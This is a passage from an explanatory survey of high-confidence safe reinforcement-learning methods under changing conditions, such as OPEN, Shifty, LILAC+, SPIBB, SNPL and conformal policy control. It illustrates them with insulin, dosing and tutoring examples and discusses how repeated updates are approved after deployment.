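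OPFV has no safety test. A designer could put a confidence bound around its average, but the bound would cover only the noise in the records. The error of 0.05 in the Saturday example would remain no matter how many viewers contributed data. A proper guarantee would also need a limit on how much one Saturday can differ from another in ways the model doesn't capture.

### When the treatment changes the patient

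Suppose a strong dose of a painkiller gives a patient 10 points of relief a day and a weak dose gives 8, but each day on the strong dose makes the patient more tolerant and permanently cuts the effect of both doses by 1%. The strong dose is always 25% better than the weak one that day, however tolerant the patient has become. But from day 24, a patient who takes the strong dose every day gets less daily relief than one who has taken the weak dose from the start. Over 90 days, the strong dose gives a total of 595 points of relief and the weak dose gives 720.

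A program that treats the decline as externally caused will choose the strong dose every day and so worsen the decline. Chandak and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a robot that wears out its motors by running when it could walk. Their 2022 algorithm, OPEN, forecasts a policy's performance whether the change comes from outside causes, the system's own actions or both.

The old records are misleading here, even with ordinary importance sampling. Suppose the patient took the strong dose on nine days in ten. Importance sampling can estimate how well the weak dose would have worked each day, but these estimates will fall over time because the strong dose was building up tolerance. A trend forecast would extend that fall into the future and underrate the weak dose, even though there would be no fall if the patient took only the weak dose.

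OPEN replaces the smooth trend with an assumption that Chandak and colleagues call higher-order stationarity, which means that conditions can change but the way they change stays the same. If π is the policy under evaluation and π′ is the policy in use during episode i, then

Pr(ρ(π, i + 1) | conditions in episode i, π′) = Pr(ρ(π, i + 1) | ρ(π, i), π′)

The assumption is that a policy's current performance reflects everything about the patient's condition that affects its performance in the next episode. This can easily be false. A patient who has developed tolerance to a drug and a patient with a cold may get the same relief from a dose today, but only the patient with the cold is likely to get more relief next week. In their experiments, Chandak and colleagues make the assumption more plausible by basing the forecast on several past episodes instead of one.

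The method first uses importance sampling to estimate the candidate's performance in each past episode. It then multiplies each estimate by the importance weight of the previous episode, which corrects for the effect that the earlier actions had on the patient. To evaluate the weak dose, it therefore relies on pairs of consecutive weak-dose days. If the patient took the weak dose on a random one day in ten, only one pair in a hundred qualifies, and it gets a weight of 100. Six months of records would contain about two such pairs.

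The program next uses regression to estimate how performance in one episode depends on performance in the previous one, then applies that relation repeatedly to forecast later episodes. Because the performance estimates used as input are noisy, the estimated slope is too shallow, even with unlimited data. Errors in the regression's outcome don't cause this bias because they average out. If the noise in the estimates varies as much as performance itself, the slope is halved, so a drug that keeps 99% of its effect from one day to the next would appear to keep about 50%.

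OPEN handles this with instrumental variables, a technique from economics. It predicts each episode's performance from the estimate for the previous episode, and uses the prediction, not the noisy estimate, as the input. This works because the error in an episode's estimate is uncorrelated with the previous episode's estimate, while the true performances in the two episodes are correlated. Chandak and colleagues prove that the estimated relation approaches the true one as data accumulate, if the true relation is linear. But the result can be very noisy if the two episodes' estimates are only weakly correlated.

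Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulations, with 30 trials at each speed of change. In two of them, the toy robot and a version of mountain car whose engine wears out, the program's actions caused all the change. A simulation of air ambulances combined wear with outside changes in demand, and the diabetes simulation had only outside change. OPEN usually predicted future performance more accurately than trend forecasting did, even for diabetes, where past doses had no lasting effect on the patient's body. They attribute this to trend forecasting's sensitivity to its settings. When conditions changed quickly, OPEN's errors could still be large. None of the simulations included a treatment that changes the patient, so the case for using OPEN on drug tolerance depends on the analogy with worn motors.

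OPEN provides no safety guarantee because it produces a single forecast without a confidence interval. Chandak and colleagues write that using it unchanged in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". They acknowledge that practitioners may therefore have to choose between intervals that wrongly assume stationarity and a more suitable forecast with no interval. The choice is easier for a clinic that only wants to know how its current policy will perform next month. The clinic can see how patients change under that policy from its own records, so it does not need the weights, but it still needs an interval.

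### A different mix of people

The guarantee holds up better when only the mix of groups changes. Giguere and colleagues studied this case in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022). Their Shifty algorithms train classifiers, which make one prediction per person. The algorithms use the same search and safety test as other Seldonian algorithms. Shifty allows each group's share of the population to change between training and use, but assumes that the distribution of characteristics and outcomes within each group stays the same.

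If the user knows the new shares, they can correct for the change with another importance weight. Suppose 20% of students in the training data are learning English, compared with 50% at the new school. Each English learner's record gets a weight of 2.5 (0.5 ÷ 0.2), and each fluent speaker's gets 0.625 (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The test then proceeds as usual.

More often, the user knows only a range. Shifty then looks for the mix of groups within the range that gives the highest upper confidence bound on harm, and it returns the model only if even that bound is acceptable. Suppose the upper bounds on the change in harm are −0.04 for fluent speakers and +0.05 for English learners:

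| Largest share of English learners | Bound for the worst mix | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.022 | new model |
| 40% | −0.004 | new model |
| 50% | +0.005 | No Solution Found |

The chance that Shifty returns an unacceptable model is at most δ, or approximately δ if it uses a t-test, whichever mix in the stated range is the real one. But a wide range makes the test harder to pass. According to Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, who reran the experiments, the original paper claims that this protection does not reduce the model's performance when there is enough training data. This claim can't hold for every range a user might state. In the example, no amount of data will make the model pass at 50% if the two bounds are close to the true values.

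The same reasoning should apply to a tutoring policy that serves many students, because each episode belongs to one student and the program can weight whole episodes by group. In the example, however, the new model passes at a share of 40% even though it may harm English learners, so protecting them would require a separate constraint.

Shifty's assumption fails if people within a group change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) gives the example of a hospital whose model treated demographic groups equally in 2019, before a disease became much more common in one of them. The paper shows that the effect on a guarantee depends on how the user measured harm. If the group has more sick people, but sick and healthy people each have the same symptoms as before, the model's error rates among the sick and among the healthy stay the same, so a guarantee about those rates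 still holds.

Other measures can drift even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If the share of the group with the disease rises from 10% to 30%, the share of patients flagged rises from 18% to 34%. The model still misses one sick patient in ten, but the share of the whole group that is sick and undetected rises from 1% to 3%. A user who expects this type of change should therefore limit the error rate among the sick. The user could also, in principle, define Shifty's groups by both demographic group and disease, so that a rise in the disease would change only the groups' shares.

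Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, start from how sensitive a model's results are to changes in the mix of people. If a model flags 30% of one group and 20% of another, shifting 10% of the population from the second group to the first raises the overall flag rate by one percentage point. A smaller gap between the groups makes the overall rate more stable. By limiting this sensitivity, they obtain fairness guarantees that hold over a range of mixes without knowing which mix will occur.

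### Sudden switches

An infection or a broken sensor can change conditions before a program has any data on the new ones. Some recent methods therefore assume that conditions switch in a pattern the program can learn, even if each switch is abrupt. They adjust the limits on individual actions instead of testing whole policies.

Tomashevskiy tested forecast-based safe distances on a simulated car merging onto a highway. Conditions had a 30% chance of changing between episodes. Removing parts of the method shows how much each one contributes:

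| Limits on the car's actions | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17.52% |
| Fixed limits | 6.72% |
| Limits based on current conditions | 2.74% |
| Limits based on forecast conditions, uncalibrated | 2.03% |
| Full method, with calibrated margins | 0.21% |

Forecasting alone added fairly little to knowing the current conditions. Calibration helped more, by widening the range of conditions the car must prepare for until that range would have covered a chosen share of recent forecast errors. Collisions also fell by more than 90% on three types of road that the researcher held out for testing.

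This method does have a probabilistic guarantee. With probability at least

1 − α − nq

the car keeps its safety margin for the next n steps. Here α is the chance that the true conditions lie outside the calibrated range, and q is the chance, at each step, that the distance to other vehicles is smaller than the predicted lower limit. With α at 2.5%, q at 0.25% and n at 10, the chance of a violation is at most 5%. The limit grows with time, reaching 50% after 100 steps and becoming meaningless after 200.

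The guarantee holds only if both predictions have the reliability given by α and q, and if the program finds an action that satisfies the limits. Calibration relies on future errors resembling recent ones, which is least likely when conditions switch to something new. The guarantee limits the chance of a dangerous moment in the near future, not the chance that a policy is worse than the baseline.

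LILAC+, which Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, presents, adds a safety budget. The program divides the remaining allowance for unsafe behaviour by the number of steps left, and allows less per step when it predicts more danger. It also becomes more cautious when it expects conditions to change faster than it can adapt. In simulated merging with strong changes, over 30 runs, these were the averages:

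| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.5 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.7 |

Fixed limits removed 97% of the violations but reduced the reward by a third. LILAC+ removed about two-thirds of the rest and reduced the reward by another 8%. It had the advantage of reading the current conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a medical dosing program would have to infer an infection from blood sugar readings.

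LILAC+ offers no probabilistic guarantee. Tomashevskiy shows that if the limits are right and at least one action satisfies them, the program will choose such an action. This is a useful check on the design, but it does not show how often the limits are wrong. Tomashevskiy warns that they may be wrong after an abrupt change of a kind the program has not seen, which is when a patient would need them most.

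Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, compares how fast conditions change with how fast the program learns. The program divides the size of the predicted change by a threshold based on changes from which it recovered safely during training. If the ratio is above 1, the program penalises risky actions during learning and uses a shield to replace any action whose predicted risk is too high. For a patient, this would mean adjusting doses more cautiously before an expected change, such as a course of steroids, than during an ordinary week.

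The experiment measured violations in the first 1,000 steps after a switch, in the worst 1,000-step period, and from 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch:

| Method | Soon after a switch | Worst period | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Learning penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Both together did best soon after a switch, but their confidence interval overlaps with that of the shield alone. The shield alone had the lowest averages on the other two measures. The experiment is also a poor test of recovery from a sudden change. Conditions had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so about 500 more switches would follow any given one within 1,000 steps. Without protection, violations were about as common soon after a switch as later, so the data don't show the rise in violations that the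 method is meant to prevent. Tomashevskiy claims fewer violations, not an unconditional guarantee, and does not fully report how much the protection reduced task performance.

A program that adapts to new conditions may forget how to handle the old ones, which matters when treating an illness that comes and goes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* tests this by repeatedly removing and restoring the legs of simulated robots, and by giving a robot arm a series of tasks next to a coffee mug that it should not tip over. The learner is told when each change occurs. One method the paper proposes subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward and discourages changes to the parts of the network that mattered in earlier tasks.

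On a two-legged running robot, this method had a safety cost of 393, compared with 7,368 for a standard learner. It also forgot less, but earned about a fifth less reward. On the robot arm, it cut the safety cost from about 112,000 to 25,000, probably in part because the arm did so little: it completed its tasks only 14% of the time, compared with 89% for the standard learner. The constraints apply only on average and come with no guarantee, so even the good result on the running robot is only evidence of fewer violations in one simulation.

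### How strong a guarantee each assumption supports

| Kind of change | Assumption that replaces smoothness | Strength of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring pattern (OPFV) | The model predicts how matching dates differ | None, only an estimate |
| Caused by the system's own actions (OPEN) | Performance changes in a fixed way that depends on current performance and the policy in use | None, only an estimate |
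| New mix of people (Shifty) | Each group stays the same and the shares stay within a stated range | Failure probability of at most δ, or about δ with a t-test |
| Sudden switch (calibrated forecasts) | Switches follow a learnable pattern and the error margins are reliable | Limited chance of a violation over the next few steps |
| Sudden switch (LILAC+, adjustment speed) | Switches resemble those the program has already handled | No probability, only fewer violations in simulation |

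## How the test changes the learning algorithm

A safety test keeps the failure probability at or below δ even if the search for a candidate is poor. But how often the algorithm finds an improvement depends on how it searches, how it divides the data and how much randomness the records contain. A designer who knows that the candidate will be tested has reason to change all three.

### Searching for a policy that will pass

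Suppose the baseline's performance is 6.5. Policy A has an estimated performance of 10 and a safety margin of 4, while policy B has an estimate of 8 and a margin of 1. A learner that maximises the estimate would submit A, which fails because its lower bound of 6 is below the baseline. If the learner maximised the lower bound instead, it would submit B, which passes with a lower bound of 7.

Submitting A would be reasonable if the estimates were exactly right. With new test data, A would pass about 42% of the time and B about 79%, but A's average gain would be slightly larger (1.5 points against 1.2) because it improves so much on the baseline when it passes. However, a high estimate with a wide margin is often due to luck. Suppose the search has a quarter as many records as the test, so its standard errors are twice as large, and the true performances of possible policies are spread around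 6.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The best guess of true performance is then 7.0 for A and 7.6 for B.

Thomas and colleagues used a slightly bolder rule in their 2015 algorithm. It chooses the policy with the highest estimated performance among those predicted to pass, and maximises the predicted lower bound only if none is predicted to pass. A policy C with an estimate of 9 and a margin of 2.4 has a lower bound of 6.6, just above the baseline, so the algorithm would choose it over B, but if the estimate is right, C passes only 53% of the time.

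It is unclear how much the choice of rule matters in practice. In SPIN's recommender simulation, searching for the highest forecast gained at least as much as searching for the highest lower bound. The lower bound should matter more when some candidates have much wider margins than others, as happens with long episodes.

### Predicting the test's result

The search cannot use the test data, but it does know how many test records there will be. It takes the average and standard deviation, s, from its own share of the data and puts the number of test records, m, into the test's formula:

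predicted lower bound = average − t × s ÷ √m

In the earlier insulin example, the estimated improvement failed the test on 25 days of data but passed on 100. A search that uses 25 days of data should therefore not reject that candidate if the test will use 100 days.

A search that relies entirely on this prediction will often fail. A candidate predicted to barely pass has roughly a 50% chance of passing the real test, and more data doesn't help because the margin and the noise shrink together. *Coding Environment Setup*, from the UMass Amherst group's programming tutorial, therefore uses a more conservative bound in the search than in the test. Doubling the margin in the search, for example, would let a borderline candidate pass about 79% of the time with a 40/60 split and δ at 10%.

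The search must also make progress when no policy looks safe yet. UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection* gives a policy that is predicted to fail the test a score of −100,000, minus the amount by which it is predicted to break each limit. The −100,000 ranks it below every policy that looks safe, and the subtracted amounts steer the search towards policies that are closer to passing.

When the search has few records, even a cautious prediction can fit chance patterns. Thomas and colleagues found that their search tended to pick policies that looked excellent and then failed. To prevent this, they mix each new policy with the initial one. If the initial policy chooses an action 40% of the time, an equal mix must choose it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm sets the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly searching for a policy using most of the search data and checking the result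 on the rest.

Mixing pulls candidates towards the initial policy, and so does the lower bound. In the earlier example, the logging policy picks each of two doses half the time, the candidate picks the first dose 80% of the time, an episode has ten decisions and every return is 1. Moving the candidate halfway back to the logging policy, so that it picks the first dose 65% of the time, cuts the variance of the weighted returns from 20.6 to 1.4 and the margin by about three-quarters. If each extra first dose brings the same small benefit, the halfway policy still keeps half the improvement, so it is much more likely to pass the test.

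The lower bound tends to be higher for policies close to the one that produced the records. If a clinic's records come from settings it has since abandoned, the search will tend to move back towards those settings rather than towards the current baseline.

### How much data to hold back

Thomas and colleagues used 20% of the data for the search and the rest for the test. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% for the search, calls the choice arbitrary and says the best split is an open question. If the bound is exact, the split affects how often the algorithm finds an improvement but not how often it makes a harmful change.

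Suppose there are 125 days of records and the search has found a candidate that truly lowers the daily low-sugar score by 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.10:

| Search days | Test days | Standard error of a search estimate | Chance that the candidate passes at δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 0.020 | 91% |
| 63 | 62 | 0.013 | 75% |
| 100 | 25 | 0.010 | 42% |

Putting more data in the test set makes a good candidate more likely to pass, but it leaves less data for finding one. With 25 search days, the standard error is two-thirds of the true benefit. The test should therefore get most of the data when there are only a few candidates or an expert has already narrowed the choice.

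With an approximate bound, a small test set can also be unsafe. In the experiments in *SNPL*, one method used 75% of the data to choose a policy and the rest to test it. With 500 records or fewer, up to 44% of the new policies it returned broke a requirement. The target was for this to happen in at most 10% of all runs, including those that returned no new policy, but the failure rate among returned policies matters to anyone who would use one.

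A learner can also submit a short list instead of one candidate. *StepCOPS* (2026), which selects among language-model policies, fixes its candidates on one part of the data and proposes a floor for each, a score that all but a chosen share of outcomes should exceed. It then counts how many outcomes in the other part fall below each floor. With 100 test outcomes and an allowed share of 10%, a single candidate passes at the 5% level if at most four outcomes fall below its floor. With five candidates, the correction for multiple tests lowers the limit for the strongest candidate from four to three. Because the limit tightens so little, a short list makes sense when the search cannot separate its best few policies.

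### Randomness that later tests need

A policy that passes the test produces the records for later tests, so the algorithm has to keep some randomness in every policy it deploys. *SNPL* requires the logging policy to give every action a probability of at least c. One term in its exact margin is proportional to 1 ÷ c, so cutting c from 50% to 5% makes that term ten times as large.

*Conformal Policy Control* suggests mixing a small share of the old policy into the new one. If the new policy follows the old one on 10% of decisions, the weights in a later evaluation of the old policy will be at most 10 per decision.

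This randomness has a cost, because some people receive an action that the program already believes to be worse. Suppose a patient makes one decision a day, the usual dose always gives a return of 1 and an alternative always gives 0.8. The program does not know this and uses importance sampling to estimate the alternative's performance with a standard error of 0.1:

| Chance of the alternative | Days needed | Return lost per day | Total return lost |
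|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 | 0.100 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 576 | 0.020 | 11.5 |
| 1% | 6,336 | 0.002 | 12.7 |

Rare experiments burden the patient less each day, but more in total for the same information. With more efficient estimators and ordinary daily variation, the totals would be closer to equal, but the total burden of rare experiments would still be no lower. Rare experiments also take longer, which is a serious drawback if the patient is changing, because after 6,336 days (17 years) the early records would be of little use.

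The people who get worse results because of randomisation may not be the ones who benefit from it later. A patient with a personal insulin calculator has some worse days now but gets better settings later. In a tutoring program, however, this year's students take the less promising lessons and next year's students get the improved course. A designer can reduce the harm by randomising only among options that experts consider about equally good.

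Thomas and colleagues saw no problems in their 2015 simulations as the policies lost nearly all their randomness. But conditions in those simulations never changed, so the program had no need to go back to actions it had stopped using.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), an algorithm by Laroche and colleagues, lets the learner change the baseline only where it has enough data. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, N, the new policy must choose that action exactly as often as the baseline does. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) describes and extends the method.

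Suppose a tutor currently gives students at a certain level exercise A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. The records contain 50 uses of A, 40 of B and 3 of C. With a threshold of 20 uses, C keeps its 20%, and the algorithm can move the other 80% to whichever of A and B works better. It uses all the records to fit a model of how students respond, then finds the policy that performs best in that model among those that meet the restriction.

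The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

[4V ÷ (1 − γ)] × √[(2 ÷ N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S ÷ δ)] − predicted gain

V is the largest possible return, γ is the discount factor, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, and the predicted gain is the improvement in the fitted model. If the predicted gain exceeds the first term, the result is negative and the formula guarantees an improvement.

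That rarely happens with realistic amounts of data. With ten situations, three actions, γ at 0.9, returns between −10 and 10 and δ at 5%, N would have to be about 4.5 million to bring the first term down to 1 point. The case for SPIBB is therefore mostly experimental. In a benchmark by Nadjahi and colleagues on randomly generated problems, SPIBB and a variant called Soft-SPIBB were the most reliable methods and tied for the best average performance. Soft-SPIBB allows small changes to rare actions but limits the total change, weighted by uncertainty. Its proven bound is looser, but it finds better policies.

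SPIBB has an advantage over importance sampling in long episodes because its error bound grows only linearly with the number of decisions if the largest possible return is fixed.

The original method requires the baseline's probabilities, which doctors' records do not contain. Simão and colleagues estimate each probability from how often the doctors chose that action in that situation. They prove that this adds a possible shortfall, which shrinks as the number of recorded episodes grows. In the ten-situation example, the added shortfall is about 4.7 points with 1,000 episodes and 1.5 with 10,000, if the user accepts an extra 2% chance of failure. In their experiments, estimating the baseline reduced performance only slightly, and the method clearly outperformed competing methods, especially on small data sets.

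SPIBB does not protect against drift. A count of 50 uses satisfies the threshold even if all of them are two years old.

### Using the same data to search and test

SNPL, short for safe noisy policy learning, selects policies and tests them on the same data. It covers single decisions, such as whether to send someone a text message. The user names a goal to improve and "guardrail" outcomes that must not get worse by more than a stated amount. The algorithm then works through a fixed list of policies:

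1. It computes a lower bound for each guardrail and takes the worst one as the policy's score.
2. It adds random noise to the score and keeps the policy if the result exceeds a noisy threshold. It stops once it has kept a set number of policies.
3. It recomputes the bounds for the policies it kept, without noise. Among those that satisfy every guardrail, it returns the one with the best estimated goal. If there are none, it returns the baseline.

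The noise makes the selection stable, which means that replacing one record changes the probability of any selection by a factor of at most e^ε. A slightly stricter failure probability is then enough to correct for using the data twice:

adjusted δ = (δ − d) × exp(−κ² ÷ 2 − κ√(ln(2/d) ÷ 2))

Here κ is ε times the square root of the number of records, and d is the number between 0 and δ that gives the largest result. *SNPL* sets κ to 0.1, which reduces a δ of 10% to about 8%.

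The paper tests the method on data from a randomised experiment at a large consumer technology company. The company gave each user one of two treatments with equal probability and recorded text-message costs and whether users stayed. The researchers used most of the 1.2 million records to build a list of 2,949 policies and kept about 13,000 for choosing among them. A new policy had to keep more users than a baseline that treated everyone alike, without raising costs by more than 50%. The researchers drew samples of various sizes from the 13,000 records and did 300 runs at each size, with δ set to 10%.

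With exact bounds and 12,000 records, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, compared with 34% for the best competing method, and its average gain was 150% larger. With approximate bounds and 1,000 records, SNPL led by about 30 percentage points. By 4,000 records, testing every policy with a standard correction for multiple tests gave larger gains than SNPL. SNPL never returned a policy that broke a requirement, but the policies' true performance was estimated from the company's data, and no users received the chosen policies.

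SNPL did much worse on simulated data with clear differences between policies. These are the results with 1,000 records:

| Method | New policy returned, 2,500 policies | New policy returned, 500 policies | Average gain, 2,500 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 25% for search | 51% | 47% | 0.051 |
| Split, 50% for search | 40% | 40% | 0.040 |
| Split, 75% for search | 21% | 21% | 0.018 |
| Test every policy, with correction | 54% | 63% | 0.036 |
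| SNPL | 20% | 19% | 0.024 |

No method returned an unsafe policy. The paper explains that SNPL is meant for long lists of policies and weak signals.

The published settings suggest another explanation. By the paper's formulas, the noise added to each score has a scale of at least 3,200 ÷ √n, where n is the number of records. With 12,000 records that is about 29, while the outcomes themselves lie between 0 and 1. If the experiments used these settings, the noisy step kept about ten policies almost at random, and the useful selection happened in the final step. SNPL would then do well when many policies on the list are good enough, because it corrects for only ten tests instead of 2,949, but badly when good policies are rare. The safety proof would still hold, but a company should not assume that the method has searched its whole list.

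### Restraining a policy instead of rejecting it

The safety test either accepts a candidate or rejects it. *Conformal Policy Control* instead limits how far an optimised policy can depart from a safe one. The combined policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

min(optimised probability, β × safe probability)

A small β reproduces the safe policy and a large one leaves the optimised policy unchanged. Suppose the safe policy chooses doses A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the optimised policy with 10%, 20% and 70%. A and B each cause harm 2% of the time, and C does so 40% of the time:

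| β | Dose A | Dose B | Dose C | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5.8% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 53% | 21% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 17.2% |
| 7 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 28.6% |

A user who tolerates a harm rate of 10% could deploy the policy with β set to 0.8, but a safety test with the same limit would reject the optimised policy.

The harm rates are unknown in practice, so the algorithm estimates them by reweighting records from the safe policy. It starts with a small β and raises it gradually. At each step, it adds an imaginary record with the worst possible loss, and it stops before the estimated harm exceeds the tolerance. The program can draw from the combined policy by sampling actions from either original policy and randomly rejecting some of them.

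The guarantee limits expected loss:

expected loss ≤ tolerance + max(tolerance, B − tolerance) × instability

B is the largest possible loss, and instability measures the relative effect of any single record on β. With a tolerance of 10%, a largest loss of 1 and an instability of 5%, the limit is 14.5%. This limit applies to the average loss over possible data sets, not to the chance of getting a bad data set. The guarantee also requires that the safe policy already meets the tolerance and that the mix of situations stays the same. The proof assumes exact weights, but the researchers have to approximate them in practice.

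In the first of three main experiments, a related method removed doubtful claims from a language model's medical answers. It kept the share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. In the second, a program chose which records to learn from in three data sets, and the method held violations of an artificial constraint at the target of 20%. In some cases the restrained program learned more accurately than the unrestrained one.

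The third experiment used a small language model to design sequences in a simulated version of a biological engineering problem. Without restraint, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no restraint, because the model wasted fewer attempts. A wasted proposal does little harm, but no clinic could accept such a high tolerance for patients. None of the three experiments involved a series of treatment decisions.

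### Are these learners too timid?

High-confidence learners are often criticized for mostly returning the baseline, and the measured rates partly support this. When Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithm on mountain car with 50 episodes and the exact cut-off bound, it never changed the policy. They also tried conservative policy iteration, an older method with guaranteed improvement, on a small maze, but it needed more episodes than their whole experiment covered to make a single change. In the text-message study, every method except SNPL kept the baseline in at least 66% of runs with exact bounds and 12,000 records.

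Timidity does harm when the baseline is poor, and δ does not limit how often the algorithm rejects a better policy.

Thomas and colleagues reply that No Solution Found means that the available data do not support a change. The user can then collect more data or relax the requirement, instead of receiving a recommendation that looks more certain than it is. This is a good answer when more data would settle the matter. Policy A from the start of this section leads the baseline by 3.5 points with a margin of 4. If that estimate holds up, it needs only about 31% more test data to pass. A policy that leads by half a point with the same margin would need 64 times its current amount of test data. An algorithm could report how much data a policy would need along with No Solution Found, so that a doctor would know whether waiting is realistic.

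A user whose algorithm returns No Solution Found may need a more cautious search rather than more data. In a regression tutorial by UMass Amherst, the algorithm had to find a line whose average squared error was between 1.25 and 2.0. It returned nothing when data were scarce. With more data, its success rate rose, then levelled off at around 80%, probably because the search kept choosing lines close to the lower limit, where a fixed share will fail the test however much data there is. The group has proved that a similar algorithm's success rate approaches 100% as data increase if some solution satisfies every requirement with a margin, but whether this holds for the tutorial's algorithm is an open question.

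Relaxing the requirement can also be sensible. A doctor who would accept a performance of 6 instead of 6.5 could approve policy A, as long as the doctor sets the lower requirement before seeing the result or tests the policy on new data. Waiting for new data is hardest to justify when the patient is changing, because the old records become less relevant while the new ones accumulate.

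## Repeated updates and monitoring after deployment

The guarantee covers only one run, but an algorithm that returns No Solution Found can test another candidate next month, and one that has just changed a patient's settings may soon change them again. Suppose a clinic tests one candidate a month for a year, each on new data at δ = 5%, and every candidate is very slightly harmful. If the tests are independent, they reject all twelve with probability 0.95¹², or 54%, so the chance of deploying at least one harmful candidate is 46%. This is a worst case, because clearly harmful candidates pass far less than 5% of the time. Still, a system that runs for years has many chances to deploy a harmful change.

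*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) presents a learner for single decisions, such as which item to recommend, and proves that "at any time t" it avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The proof adds the failure probabilities of two bounds at one time, so it does not limit the chance of deploying a worse policy at some point during the whole run. The learner never did so in the paper's experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee that result.

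### Dividing the failure probability

The simplest repair is to run each of the twelve tests at δ/12, or about 0.42%. The chance of any bad deployment during the year is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The price is a wider margin. In the earlier insulin example, where the estimated daily low-sugar score fell by 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the candidate passed a 5% test after 32 held-out days. If the clinic holds back 80% of its records for testing and uses new records each time, these are the requirements:

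| Schedule | δ per test | Held-out days needed | Held-out days available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, not divided | 5% | 32 | 24 |
| Monthly, divided by 12 | 0.42% | 82 | 24 |
| Quarterly, divided by 4 | 1.25% | 59 | 72 |
| Yearly | 5% | 32 | 292 |

A clinic that tests every month would never approve this candidate, but one that tests every quarter could. For a single patient, testing less often is probably the better way to get a yearly guarantee, and it matches how often doctors readjust settings.

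A system with no planned end date has no fixed number of tests to divide δ by. It could use half of δ in the first year, a quarter in the second and so on, but that would leave only 0.16% for the whole fifth year. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) avoids this by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. Each test uses part of the allowance, which becomes available again once the test falls outside the window. In the paper's simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals per 15 time points. The system can keep learning indefinitely, but over 150 time points it may make about two bad approvals on average.

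In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) plan a series of updates before any of the candidates exist. They use past learning runs to estimate how much each possible update would gain and how likely it is to do harm. They then choose the update times that maximize expected performance while keeping the expected number of harmful updates within a budget. In the leading term of their formula, the wait between updates grows with the logarithm of the number of possible update times divided by the budget. With 60 possible times, cutting the budget from 0.1 to 0.01 increases that term by only about a third.

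In a simulation with clear improvements and a budget of 0.01, this schedule captured 82% of the gain from updating at every opportunity, compared with 53% for the best fixed interval. Splitting the budget equally among the updates lost at most 6 percentage points in any of the tests, which included data from a large stroke trial, so equal splitting is a reasonable rule. The method assumes that the population stays the same, and it limits how often updates do harm but not how much harm they do. The schedule also relies on estimated risks, which may be too low.

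### Which policy to beat

Zhou and colleagues compare each new policy with the one it replaces. If the test tolerates small losses, they can add up over repeated updates. Feng and colleagues simulated updates to a diagnostic program under a test that allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points on one measure if another improved. Each update lowered either the share of sick people detected or the share of healthy people cleared by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The updates alternated which measure they lowered, so every pair of updates lowered both by 1.25 points. Twenty such updates would lower each measure by 12.5 points, although every update stayed within the allowed loss. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

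Comparing updates only with the original version has a different weakness, because an update can beat the original and still be much worse than the current version. SPIN's pseudocode compares only with the original, so it could replace a very good learned policy with a mediocre one. Feng and colleagues instead require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. In their simulations, this prevented the decline without greatly reducing the number of good updates approved.

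### Reusing test data and stopping early

Collecting new test data for every update is expensive, so a designer may want to reuse the same held-out days, as SPIN partly does. Later versions can then fit those days without working well for the patient, a problem that also arises when a failed candidate is retested.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) limits the damage from reusing test data by telling the developer only whether each update passed. After twelve updates, there are 4,095 tests the developer could have run, depending on the earlier results. Dividing δ equally among them leaves 0.0012% per test. With normally distributed averages, each test then needs about 6.6 times as much data as a single 5% test for the same margin. The clinic collects those data only once, whereas twelve new data sets, each tested at δ/12, would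 need in total about 31 times as much as a single 5% test. But the t-test's assumption of normality is least reliable at such extreme thresholds, and a test set kept for a year will no longer represent a patient who has changed.

The equal division is also wasteful because it reserves most of δ for tests that never happen. Feng and colleagues pass an approved update's share of δ on to later tests and account for the similarity between successive versions. In their experiments, their method approved substantially more good updates while controlling the error rate.

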